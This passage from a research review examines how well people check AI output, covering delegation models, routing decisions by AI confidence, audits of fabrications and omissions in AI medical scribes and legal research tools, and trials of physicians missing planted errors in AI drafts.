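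The jump in delegation is probably more gradual in real workplaces. When Huang and colleagues add a penalty that grows as workers delegate more, workers delegate only some of their tasks and the jump becomes gradual, although the losses remain. They also show how to estimate the model, using data on one clinician who read 38 chest X-rays. The clinician got every finding right in 17 cases when working alone and in 15 with AI help, while the AI alone did so in 14. With AI help, average reading time fell from 173 seconds to 117. This is consistent with a worker trading accuracy for time, but a difference of two cases could easily be chance, and they present the data as an illustration of the method rather than a test.

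### Early experiments and what followed

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua tested the effort argument on 181 professional recruiters. Each recruiter reviewed 44 applications for a job that required mathematical ability and decided whom to interview. Dell'Acqua could score these decisions because the applications came from people who had taken a standard skills test. He randomly assigned each recruiter a perfect AI, one that was right about 85% of the time, one that was right about 75% of the time, or no AI. The recruiters knew how accurate their AI was, practised with it first, and earned up to $20 extra for accuracy.

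Recruiters with any AI did better on average than those without. But those with the 75% AI did better than those with the 85% AI, and they spent more time on each application. The difference in accuracy was statistically significant on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, but not on the decision to interview or reject alone. The more experienced recruiters accounted for most of the benefit of the weaker AI. They also did worse with the perfect AI, because they kept overruling it. The analysis excluded 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, though including them gave consistent results. The experiment is suggestive evidence, from a fairly small sample, that the break-even point can matter in practice.

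*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average the combination did worse than the better of people or AI alone, so it failed the strict test for complementarity. It did better where people alone outperformed the AI. The losses were mainly in tasks that ended in a decision, while MIT Sloan, where the study originated, lists creating content among the more promising uses. Reviewing a draft involves some content creation and some decision-making. The search covered studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, according to the abstract on The Living Library, so the average is weak evidence about people working with current language models.

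One possible reason for the poor average is that participants had no chance to learn when to trust the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only 10 gave participants the right answers as they went along. Without such feedback, the human and AI together scored 0.17 standard deviations below the better of the two alone. With it, they scored 0.12 above, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. When the AI also explained its answers, they scored 0.31 below without feedback and 0.30 above with it. No study had assigned feedback at random, so something else about the 10 papers may explain the difference.

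If feedback helps, lawyers should benefit more than doctors, because opponents and judges point out invented cases, while a doctor will probably never hear about a false entry such as "lungs clear".

### Dividing the cases between people and AI

An organisation can also stop asking people to check everything. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky worked out which cases a person should see and what information the AI should give them about those cases. In their fact-checking test, people recruited online judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. About two thirds of the statements were. For each statement, OpenAI's GPT-4o, without web access, supplied a probability *x* that it was true. The researchers calibrated these probabilities so that about 70% of the statements rated at 70% were true.

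The method rests on one function, *V*(*x*), the share of statements that people classify correctly after seeing the probability *x*. Software that follows the AI is right with probability max(*x*, 1 − *x*), so it gets 90% right when *x* is 0.9 and also when *x* is 0.1. If

*V*(*x*) < max(*x*, 1 − *x*),

the person makes the result worse, and the software should decide the case itself. Otherwise it should pass the case to a person. Once researchers have measured *V*, they can predict how any such division of labour will perform, without running a new experiment for each one. This assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, and not on its wording or on which other cases the software has taken away.

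In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw *x*. They could search the web, and they earned 35 cents for each correct answer plus a chance of winning $20. After each statement they learned the right answer. They classified 73.5% correctly, almost the same as the 73.3% the AI would have achieved alone. They got 62% right when *x* was 0.5 and the AI could only guess, but they did worse than the AI when *x* was below 0.33 or above 0.69.

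Participants also made less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when *x* was 0.5. This resembles Dell'Acqua's result, except that these participants still overruled the AI. If they had simply stopped paying attention, they would have copied the AI and matched its accuracy. A loss of accuracy from overruling the AI can't occur in Dell'Acqua's own model, which assumes that anybody who makes an effort gets the right answer.

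Agarwal and colleagues attribute most of the loss to overconfidence. Of the statements that participants rated as definitely false, 29% were true. Giving their own information its proper weight would have raised accuracy by an estimated 1.7 percentage points, out of a possible 2.2, while doing the same for the AI's information would have added only 0.1. The reduced effort did little harm to accuracy overall, although it made people's own judgement 2.7 points less accurate on statements that the AI rated as probably false. Professionals may make different errors. *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them* (Krass, 2025) reports Moehring's account of an experiment with more than 225 radiologists, who judged their own information well but gave the AI too little weight. The AI alone beat about three quarters of them, yet having it did not make them more accurate on average.

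The second stage, in September 2024, tested the predictions with 2,000 new participants. Each worked under five arrangements. The times below are averages over all statements, including those that no person saw.

| Who decides | What the person sees from the AI | Correct | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI if confident, otherwise a person | Its probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| AI if confident, otherwise a person | No individual prediction | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
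| AI alone (calculated) | – | 73.3% | None |
| Always a person | One of three levels | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| Always a person | Its probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| Always a person | No individual prediction | 68.9% | 48 seconds |

The arrangement most like sign-off, in which a person sees the AI's answer and decides every case, fails the strict test for complementarity because the AI does better alone. Letting the AI decide the cases it is confident about and giving people the rest passes the test. Most of the gain comes from this division. Showing people the AI's predictions on their cases as well adds 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. This makes sense, because a rating of 45% or 60% gives the reader very little information. The predictions do help when people must decide every case, raising accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3%.

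More elaborate cooperation would hardly have helped either. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the best possible way of combining the participants' probabilities with the AI's would have reached 75.3%. Their forecasts for the five arrangements were all within two points of the results. The largest error was for people working without AI predictions, who did somewhat better than forecast, probably because statements that are easy for the AI are also slightly easier for people.

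The 2026 version also estimates the effect of a much better AI. GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model in mid-2026, classified 86.4% of statements correctly with web access. If people made every decision with its help, predicted accuracy would fall to 83.0%. The best division of statements between people and the AI still gives people 13.9%, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but it beats the AI alone by only 0.4 percentage points. Nobody ran this version with real participants, and the estimate assumes that people would treat a 90% from Sol exactly as they treated a 90% from GPT-4o.

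### Would the same division work for drafts?

These results are a serious argument for replacing some human checks. People reviewing a good AI may introduce more errors than they correct, and they could use the time they spend on questions the AI has already settled for other work. Some checks in legal review can already be replaced. If software confirms that the cited cases exist, the partner has more time to read them.

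But most review of drafts differs from fact-checking because the reviewer can accept the text by doing nothing. The fact-checkers had to move a slider on every statement, whether or not they agreed with the AI. Editing a draft takes more work than leaving it alone, so doctors may well overrule an AI scribe too rarely, whereas the fact-checkers overruled GPT-4o too often. Moehring limits the findings to classification algorithms. He told Krass that researchers have no natural benchmark for the best way to use generative AI's output.

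Dividing the cases also requires a reliable measure of confidence. Agarwal and colleagues could calibrate theirs because they had nearly 42,000 statements with known answers. A hospital would need a large set of notes that somebody had checked against the recordings, and would have to repeat this work whenever the software or the patients changed much.

Even when questions have known answers, confidence may not identify the ones where people can help. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested this on questions ranging from reading long texts to spotting deceptive behaviour by an AI. On the 952 test questions, GPT-5-mini alone got 68.9% right and a majority vote of lay participants got 49.9%. Routing questions to people according to confidence raised the total to 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points. Perfect routing would have gained 8.9 points,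 because people were right where the AI was wrong on 8.9% of the questions. On the deception questions, the AI's confidence did not indicate whether it was right. The study was far too small to confirm a gain of 0.4 points, and experts might have contributed more than lay people did.

Xu and colleagues also showed participants the AI's two most likely answers on the questions where it was least confident. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The gain was 17.4 points where the AI's own answer was correct, but only 5.3 points, and statistically uncertain, where the AI was wrong, which is where a reviewer is most needed.

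*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a task closer to reading a long draft. Participants checked the step-by-step record of an AI agent that used a computer to answer questions, and they missed small errors with large consequences. A redesigned display, which set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but their final accuracy barely changed.

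Longer notes are also more likely to contain an error that nobody checks. Suppose a note contains 50 statements, the software accurately rates each as 99% likely to be correct, and its errors are independent. If nobody reads statements rated that high, about 40% of such notes will contain at least one error. A fact-checking service can tolerate a 1% error rate, but a hospital can't if the errors include drug doses. The hospital would have to set its threshold for review by the harm each kind of error does as well as by the AI's confidence.

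Omissions fall outside the scheme altogether, because the software has no sentence to attach a probability to.

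## What audits find in AI drafts

The models so far take the number of errors in a draft as given. Auditors try to measure it by comparing drafts with a recording, a transcript or a checklist of important facts, and counting the differences.

### Three scribes, 565 notes

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes and audited the resulting 565 notes. Fifty-seven consultations were British recordings of real clinicians with actors as patients, 45 were simulated American visits, and the researchers wrote the other 40. None of the scribes had access to a patient record.

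AI models did the auditing, in two stages. First, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 searched every note twelve times, with most searches looking for one particular kind of mistake. It flagged 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 important enough to keep. Then the same model and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judged each of these separately against the full transcript, with instructions to reject it if doing so was at all defensible. A third model settled disagreements. That left 618 findings, and 177 notes (31.3%) contained at least one. The findings include repeats because several searches could turn up the same mistake. Fox and colleagues estimate that they cover about 265 distinct errors.

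Two of the scribes included physical examinations in the notes of telephone calls, across ten consultations. In one call, the clinician says they would normally examine the patient but cannot, yet the draft has an examination section describing the rash. Auditors can be certain that these examinations didn't happen because nobody can examine a patient by telephone. For an in-person visit, as in the "lungs clear" example, a transcript can't show whether the clinician did the examination, so the error may be more common than the telephone cases suggest.

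The largest group of findings concerned allergies and medicines. In one recorded consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, but the draft listed an aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed it might withhold aspirin during a heart attack. The scribes also filled in missing patient details. One draft named a patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy, when the patient's name was inaudible. Other drafts listed tests as done when the doctor had only planned them.

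The "one in three" figure depends heavily on which consultations are included. The rate was 43% for notes from the British recordings, 28% for the American visits and 17% for the consultations that Fox and colleagues wrote. A scribe connected to the patient's record would know the patient's name and sex and the date of the visit, so it is useful to have the overall rate without invented identities and dates, which is 24.8%.

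Fox and colleagues work at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI and benefits if hospitals believe that scribes make many errors and that these errors are hard to measure. They declare this interest, used none of the company's products in the audit, and published their prompts and all 618 findings. They do not name the scribes or release the full notes, so outsiders can repeat the method but can't recheck the figures for each product.

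Public testers in Ontario also found problems in every product they tried. According to the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), staff from the province's health agency and ministry tested 20 vendors' scribes and found that 45% fabricated content and 30% produced incomplete documentation. CP24 (2026) reports that most of the systems recorded a different drug from the one prescribed in the test conversations. These figures are shares of products, so a scribe that fabricated content once counts the same as one that did so in every note.

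### The same notes under different instructions

Fox and colleagues also tested how much their result depended on their method. They had Claude Opus 5 judge the 1,295 proposed errors in 115 of the notes again. This time they told it to keep any that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if the error was minor or arguable. The model, the notes and the transcripts stayed the same.

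| Judge | Instruction | Proposed errors upheld | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Reject if defensible | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Reject if defensible | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model for ties | Reject if defensible | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Keep if worth correcting | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The new, more lenient instruction raised the share of proposed errors that the model upheld from 9.3% to 79.0%. Every error that survived the strict process also survived the lenient one, so the two instructions mostly apply different thresholds on the same scale. The increase was larger for some kinds of error. For complaints about text under the wrong heading, the share upheld rose from 4.3% to 88.5%.

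Neither the strict count nor the lenient one is the true error rate. A safety officer who wants to know how many drafts contain something dangerous will probably prefer the strict count, although it misses some real errors. The lenient instruction is closer to the question a doctor is supposed to ask before signing.

The choice also changes the detection rate. The strict process found 1.2 errors per note in this sample, and the lenient one found 8.9. Suppose each finding is a separate error, and a doctor corrects exactly one error in each note, one that both processes counted. Her detection rate is 83% on the strict count and 11% on the lenient one. A hospital that reads "doctors catch 83% of errors" therefore needs to know who decided what counted as an error.

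Other vendors' studies, which Fox and colleagues review, show the same dependence on what counts as an error. In one, the share of notes with a false statement fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when the researchers stopped counting clinically reasonable inferences as errors. The rate also depends on whether it is measured per sentence or per note. In another study, 50 doctors checked 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes and found invented content in 1.47% of them. At that rate, if errors are independent, 36% of 30-sentence notes would contain at least one sentence with invented content, which is close to the first study's 35.2%.

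Human judges did not settle which standard is right. Fox and colleagues showed samples of the proposed errors to two clinicians, who did not know which ones the strict process had upheld. One clinician, a study author, accepted 20 of 21 upheld errors, and the other, who was independent, accepted all 12 in a different sample. But between them they also accepted all 13 errors in their samples that the strict process had rejected. Perhaps their own standard was closer to the lenient one, or perhaps people who are asked to check a flag tend to agree with it. The samples contained no deliberately false flags, which would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

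### Missed errors or a different standard

This ambiguity matters most when people and software disagree about the same notes. Fox and colleagues cite a study of 385 consultations in five countries by Bergman and colleagues, who all work for the vendor of the AI scribe they tested. An automated reviewer flagged errors in 24.4% of the AI notes, while clinicians working without it flagged errors in 6.2%.

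The ratio of the two figures would mean that clinicians notice only a quarter of the faulty notes if all the automated flags were right and the clinicians had flagged some of the same notes. If the software flagged many notes that weren't faulty, the clinicians may have missed very little.

Some evidence supports each reading. The two clinicians in Fox and colleagues' study accepted nearly every error pointed out to them, which suggests that doctors recognize such errors when shown them but overlook them when reading unaided. However, when Bergman and colleagues asked ten clinicians whether flagged errors were genuine, their agreement scored only 0.24, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, so there was hardly a common clinical standard to apply. Both explanations probably contribute to the gap between 24.4% and 6.2%.

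A fairly simple experiment could test whether the clinicians missed errors or applied a different standard. Researchers could show them the software's flags on the notes they had passed, mixed with false flags. If the clinicians accepted the real flags and rejected the false ones, they had missed errors. If they rejected most of both, they had a different standard.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in 2024. The 31 physicians who volunteered used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts from their own visits. They reported omissions in 18% of these drafts, invented statements in 11.5%, and real remarks that the scribe had wrongly included or attributed to the wrong person in 9.3%. Most errors were mild or moderate, but 19 drafts (5.3%)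 contained one that the physician thought could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. At that rate, the pilot would have produced about 400 such drafts, but the rated drafts may not be representative, because the physicians were early adopters and most rated fewer drafts than the pilot team had requested.

About a third of the drafts had some fault, almost exactly the same proportion as in Fox and colleagues' audit. The match is largely a coincidence, because the physicians counted many trivial faults that the strict process would have excluded.

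The physicians had been in the room, but their survey answers include only the errors they noticed when asked to look, so this kind of audit cannot show how many errors signers miss. Fox and colleagues counted errors without involving a signer, so their count cannot show how many a signer would catch. To measure a detection rate, researchers need to know what is wrong with a draft independently of the reviewer and then watch the reviewer work. They usually do this by planting errors in the draft.

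### What drafts leave out

When people audit AI drafts, omissions usually make up most of the errors they find. Biro (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, used scripts based on 11 real outpatient visits. Medical residents read the doctor's part aloud to two commercial scribes, then reviewed the 44 resulting drafts and found 127 errors. Omissions accounted for 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's. Fox and colleagues also cite an earlier study of notes that ChatGPT-4 wrote from transcripts, in which omissions made up 86% of errors.

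Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, played 14 simulated visits to five digital scribes and marked the notes against a checklist of key facts. On average, the scribes omitted or got wrong 26% of those facts, and omissions made up 76% of the errors. Of the 13 errors that the researchers judged could cause severe harm or death, nine involved omissions. For example, two scribes left out a pregnant patient's aspirin allergy.

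Omissions were only 23% of the findings in Fox and colleagues' audit, which reflects the strict review process more than any improvement in the scribes. The process upheld 24.6% of the proposed errors in its search for fabricated content but only 6.1% of those in its search for omissions. The rates differ because an invented fact is plainly absent from the transcript, while someone has to judge whether a missing fact belonged in the note. If the process had upheld both at the same rate, omissions would have been the largest class. In 10 of the 40 rejections that Fox and colleagues examined, the process rejected an omission because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note, though a clinician who doesn't find an allergy under "Allergies" may well call that an omission.

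Omissions also make up a larger share of errors when a scribe makes fewer errors of other kinds, even if it leaves out just as much. The share of notes with an omission avoids this problem. Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% that Taylor and colleagues found.

Summaries of existing records seem to show a similar pattern. According to *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?*, Grolleau and colleagues (2026) found false statements in 2 of 100 summaries by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and omissions in 25. Overall ratings can easily hide omissions. In *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, each of six scribes left something out, but evaluators rated all six scribes' notes "good" or "excellent".

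Anderson and colleagues' data also help show where in the software omissions arise. The transcripts from four of the scribes averaged 13.9 errors that could have affected the note, but only about a fifth did, so the language model can evidently compensate for many transcription errors. Since the notes averaged 16.4 errors per visit across all five scribes, most of the errors probably came from the step that turns the transcript into a note, and better microphones would help less than one might expect.

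The five scribes' errors were not independent. Their individual error rates ranged from 17% to 46%, so independent failures would have led all five to omit or garble the same fact about 0.1% of the time. They did so for 4.3% of the facts. Some facts are evidently hard for every scribe, much as Littlewood and colleagues' model of software faults would predict. But for 60% of the facts, some scribes were right and others wrong. A hospital that compared two scribes' drafts of the same visit would therefore find many omissions, though not those that both drafts share.

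Biro points out that doctors have to remember the visit to notice an omission, which becomes harder after they have seen several more patients. Automated checkers are also worse at catching omissions than false statements. Audits of this kind can't catch every omission, however. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University told Federal Practitioner that a scribe can only document what people say aloud. If a doctor sees a suspicious mole and doesn't mention it, it will be missing from the draft, the transcript and the auditor's list of errors.

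### AI notes and doctors' notes

Reddy and colleagues tested whether AI scribes, despite their errors, write better notes than clinicians, and found that they write worse ones. The study was for the Veterans Health Administration, which runs health care for former members of the US military. The University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes how 11 AI scribes and 18 human note-takers, including physicians, pharmacists and nurses, wrote notes from recordings of five standardised visits. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing the source, and the human notes scored higher on all five visits. HealthDay (2026) reports that the gap was widest for a patient with back pain, where the human notes scored 43.8 out of 50 and the AI notes 20.3, and that the AI scribes did worst on thoroughness. Federal Practitioner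 adds that the gap was wider when there was background noise or the speaker wore a mask.

*A comparative analysis of AI scribes versus human documentation* (Foo, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite ranking in Australia. Four AI scribes averaged between 40 and 45 points on a similar scale, and the general practitioners averaged 38, although the overall difference was not statistically significant. The study had only four consultations and three raters. One rater gave the doctors' notes an average of 27, and another gave them 46.

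The doctors' working conditions may explain much of the disagreement. In Foo and colleagues' Australian study, doctors had to run the consultation and write the notes, while the note-takers in Reddy and colleagues' American study only had to listen to a recording. The Australian setup is closer to a real clinic, but its sample is too small to support firm conclusions. The American result is less likely to be due to chance, since the humans did better on every visit and in all ten aspects of quality. But it does not show that a busy doctor would write a better note than the AI scribe.

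The raters in Australia also marked the doctors down for "hallucinations" when their notes included things nobody had said during the consultation, such as that a patient had a high body mass index when only weight had come up, or which blood tests the doctor meant to order. These statements may well have been true. Raters who check notes only against the transcript will count a doctor's unspoken reasoning, or a scribe's sensible inference, as an invention.

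Neither Reddy and colleagues nor Foo and colleagues scored AI drafts that doctors had edited, so neither study could test whether doctors and AI together write better notes than either alone. Anderson told Federal Practitioner that Reddy and colleagues' study leaves out the edited note "that would actually go into the chart".

### Four kinds of legal error

The best-known error rates in law come from *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), which tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on more than 200 research questions. These tools search a legal database before they answer, and LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Depending on the tool, 17% to 33% of answers contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim. These rates are out of date and are weak evidence about the tools lawyers use today.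 They also measure errors in answers to research questions, so they cannot be converted into errors per brief.

These rates also depend on whether incomplete answers are counted. One of the tools, Ask Practical Law AI, gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions, often by refusing. False answers made up at least 17% of all its responses but more than 40% of the complete ones. A lawyer who reads only the complete answers would encounter errors at the higher rate.

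The kinds of error that Magesh and colleagues describe have stayed more relevant than the error rates they report. Reviewers can usefully sort the errors by which check exposes them.

| Error | Check that exposes it | Easier check that it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case or statute | Searching for it in a legal database | Reading the brief |
| False quotation | Searching the source for the quoted words | Confirming that the source exists |
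| Real case cited for something it does not say | Reading the case | Confirming that the case exists and any quotation is accurate |
| Outdated law | Looking up later decisions and legislation | Reading the cited case |

Magesh and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4 for comparison, and it produced a fake Connecticut statute on online dating services. A reviewer can detect the error by looking up the section number.

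When a draft attributes a statement to a real source, the reviewer has to check more than whether the source exists. Westlaw's tool, for example, described a paragraph in Rule 4007 of the federal bankruptcy rules that the rule does not contain. A reviewer can't search for the exact words of a paraphrase like this, so they have to read the rule.

When a cited case is real but does not support the claim, the mismatch can be obvious. Magesh and colleagues asked Ask Practical Law AI why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, the decision that legalised same-sex marriage across the United States. It answered that she was concerned about imports of copyrighted works, but she had actually joined the majority. Most American lawyers would notice this without opening the case. A brief that turns a judge's passing remark into a holding, or stretches a ruling about one kind of contract to cover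 another, is much harder to catch. The reviewer has to read closely, and competent lawyers may disagree about whether the case supports the point. As with omissions in clinical notes, the number of these errors an audit finds therefore depends on how strict the reader is.

A reviewer can read a cited case carefully and still miss that its law is outdated. When asked about abortion regulations, LexisNexis's tool gave the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* as the current standard, although the Supreme Court had overruled *Casey* in 2022. A reviewer who opens *Casey* will find the test there. The error shows up in a citator, a database service that lists what later courts have done with a case. The citator's warning is hard to miss if a court has overruled the whole decision. If a later court rejected only one of several points, the reviewer has to work out whether the brief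 relies on that point. In effect, the draft contains an omission, because it leaves out the later decision that would correct it.

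## Experiments on clinicians reviewing AI drafts

Few researchers have measured how many planted errors clinicians find in the kind of text they sign. The best-known experiment had 20 reviewers and four planted errors.

### Four faulty replies to patients

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro and colleagues gave 20 practising primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained serious errors. The physicians edited the replies as they saw fit and "sent" them.

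One draft misspelt the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each of the four errors, and that on average they missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. One physician addressed all four errors. Only five flagged the ketoacidosis, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. With 20 participants, the detection rate is only a rough estimate. If seven out of 20 catch an error, the true share among similar physicians could be anywhere from about 15% to 59%.

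Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so at least four physicians in 20 must have edited each faulty draft without correcting the error. A hospital that used edit rates to measure how carefully its doctors review drafts would count those physicians as careful.

Afterwards, 95% of the physicians called the drafts helpful, 90% called them trustworthy and 75% called them safe to use. At least 14 of the 15 who called them safe had just sent a reply with an error in it. A physician who overlooks an error has no reason to think the draft unsafe, so surveys like this are very weak evidence of how well review works.

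Nobody in the study answered the messages without AI, so it can't show that AI caused the misses or test for complementarity. Fifteen physicians did not flag the ketoacidosis. If 15 would also have missed it when writing their own reply, the draft did no harm, but if only three would have, the draft misled 12 of them. The study is still decent evidence that this kind of review lets most errors through. It also lacks a group that reviewed replies drafted by a nurse or a colleague, so the misses may reflect a general difficulty in finding mistakes in text that somebody else has written.

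A simulation also leaves out the option clinicians have in practice to ignore the draft. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 staff at a New York health system used only 19.4% of their drafts.

### Reviewing AI and human drafts blind

The Google study *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) compared AI drafts with human ones. A system called g-AMIE interviewed patient actors by text, under instructions not to give them medical advice, then wrote a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and a message to the patient. A group of 20 early-career physicians and a group of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants did the same job. More experienced physicians reviewed the results for 60 scenarios without knowing who had written them, with the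 full transcript on the same screen.

The reviewers approved 93.3% of the AI's messages, some after editing. They approved the same share of messages from nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and 80% of those from the junior physicians. Reviewers evidently approve most drafts regardless of who wrote them. But because they didn't know which drafts came from the AI, the study can't show how doctors review drafts that they know came from an AI they trust.

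Other physicians then rated the diagnoses before and after the reviewers' edits. The edits to the AI's notes improved the diagnoses in 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. The edits to the junior physicians' notes improved the diagnoses in 12. The leading diagnosis was right in 81.7% of scenarios when the AI did the interview, against 53.3% when the junior physicians did, so reviewers of the AI's notes probably had fewer mistakes to fix and more correct diagnoses that they could make worse.

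The raters' judgments may not be conclusive, however. Vedadi and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement in diagnoses or plans after editing, but they suggest that reviewers and raters had different purposes, since some reviewers edited for billing or for the next clinician. Many of the edits shortened the AI's long notes rather than correcting errors.

The reviewers did better with invented details. Vedadi and colleagues report that reviewers consistently corrected these, which the AI produced at a rate of 12.5%, no higher than the rate at which the human groups misremembered things. The transcript beside the note probably helped. This result is encouraging, but the researchers planted no errors and don't report how many corrections reviewers made, so it doesn't provide a detection rate.

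### Writing by hand and editing a draft

Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, compared edited AI drafts with unaided writing, a comparison Biro and colleagues did not make. Six emergency physicians at a hospital in Seoul wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases without AI. After an hour's break, they edited drafts for the same cases from a small language model that ran on the hospital's own computers. Three other physicians scored the notes from 1 to 5 without knowing how each was written.

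| | Written by hand | AI draft, unedited | AI draft, edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Clinical usefulness | 3.85 | 4.16 | 4.17 |

The edited notes were better than the hand-written ones on every measure, and the median time per note fell from 69.5 to 32 seconds. Compared with the unedited drafts, the edited notes were more concise, equally useful, and slightly less complete and less correct. The combination of physician and AI therefore passes the strict test for complementarity only on conciseness.

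The losses from editing are small and may not be real. The raters saw each unedited draft six times, once beside each physician's notes, and might have come to recognise it. When Song and colleagues used only the first rating of each case, drafts and edited notes differed significantly only in conciseness. The raters also agreed rather poorly about correctness.

Song and colleagues then searched the 50 drafts for errors and found six omissions and one false statement. The false statement recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced left it in.

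Five out of six is a much better rate than Biro and colleagues found, but it is based on a single error. The physicians had also already written up the same patient by hand, an advantage that a doctor using an AI scribe doesn't have. That order matters, since Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes clinicians who deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view.

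Of the 36 notes that physicians wrote by hand for the cases with the six omissions, 21 (58%) left out the same item. A human author would therefore not necessarily have avoided every gap in an AI draft. Song and colleagues take the shared omissions as a sign that the items were minor.

The figure could also mean that doctors and the AI overlook the same things. If so, a doctor's review gives little protection against the omissions the AI tends to make, because a doctor who would have left an item out herself is unlikely to notice that it is missing from the draft. The researchers checked the edited notes for the invented splint but not for the missing items, so it is unclear whether editing restored any of them.

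### Faulty advice about a diagnosis

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had all taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. To test for automation bias, the researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

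About 70% of participants chose to consult the AI, according to NEJM Clinician. Physicians with sound AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning quality, and those with faulty ones scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the adjusted gap on those cases was about 28 points.

Automation bias, the explanation given in the trial's abstract, probably doesn't account for the whole gap. The comparison group had unaltered advice on all six cases. The other group had faulty advice on three, which may have misled them, but they also went without good advice on those cases. Physicians with no AI might also have scored well below 84.9%. The trial can't show whether the course helped, because everybody had taken it.

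*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, used a similar design with a newer model. Its 72 physicians, who had AI training, could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, and the AI's advice again contained serious errors in three. Half also saw cues about how reliable the AI was in general and on each case, and they scored 7.6 points higher than the others. Both groups had access to the faulty advice, so the trial measures the benefit of the cues, not the harm from the errors.

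Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, come closer to isolating that damage. They asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer multiple-choice questions alone, then showed them an AI's answer with its cited sources and let them change their answers. The errors in the AI's answers were its own, not planted by the researchers. Overall, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

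In the published counts, the AI was wrong in 92 of 736 decisions. The physicians were right in 48 of those 92 (52%) before seeing its answer and in 31 (34%) afterwards. That 18-point drop is the harm from bad advice alone, and it occurred even though the physicians had committed to an answer first. But the AI was right in 87.5% of all the decisions, so the physicians would have done better on average by copying it. Physicians using the AI did comfortably better than unaided physicians but still failed the strict test for complementarity.

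Like the fact-checkers who used sliders, these physicians had to give an answer either way. A draft goes out as it is if nobody changes it, so errors in drafts could well do more harm.

### Which errors, and which reviewers

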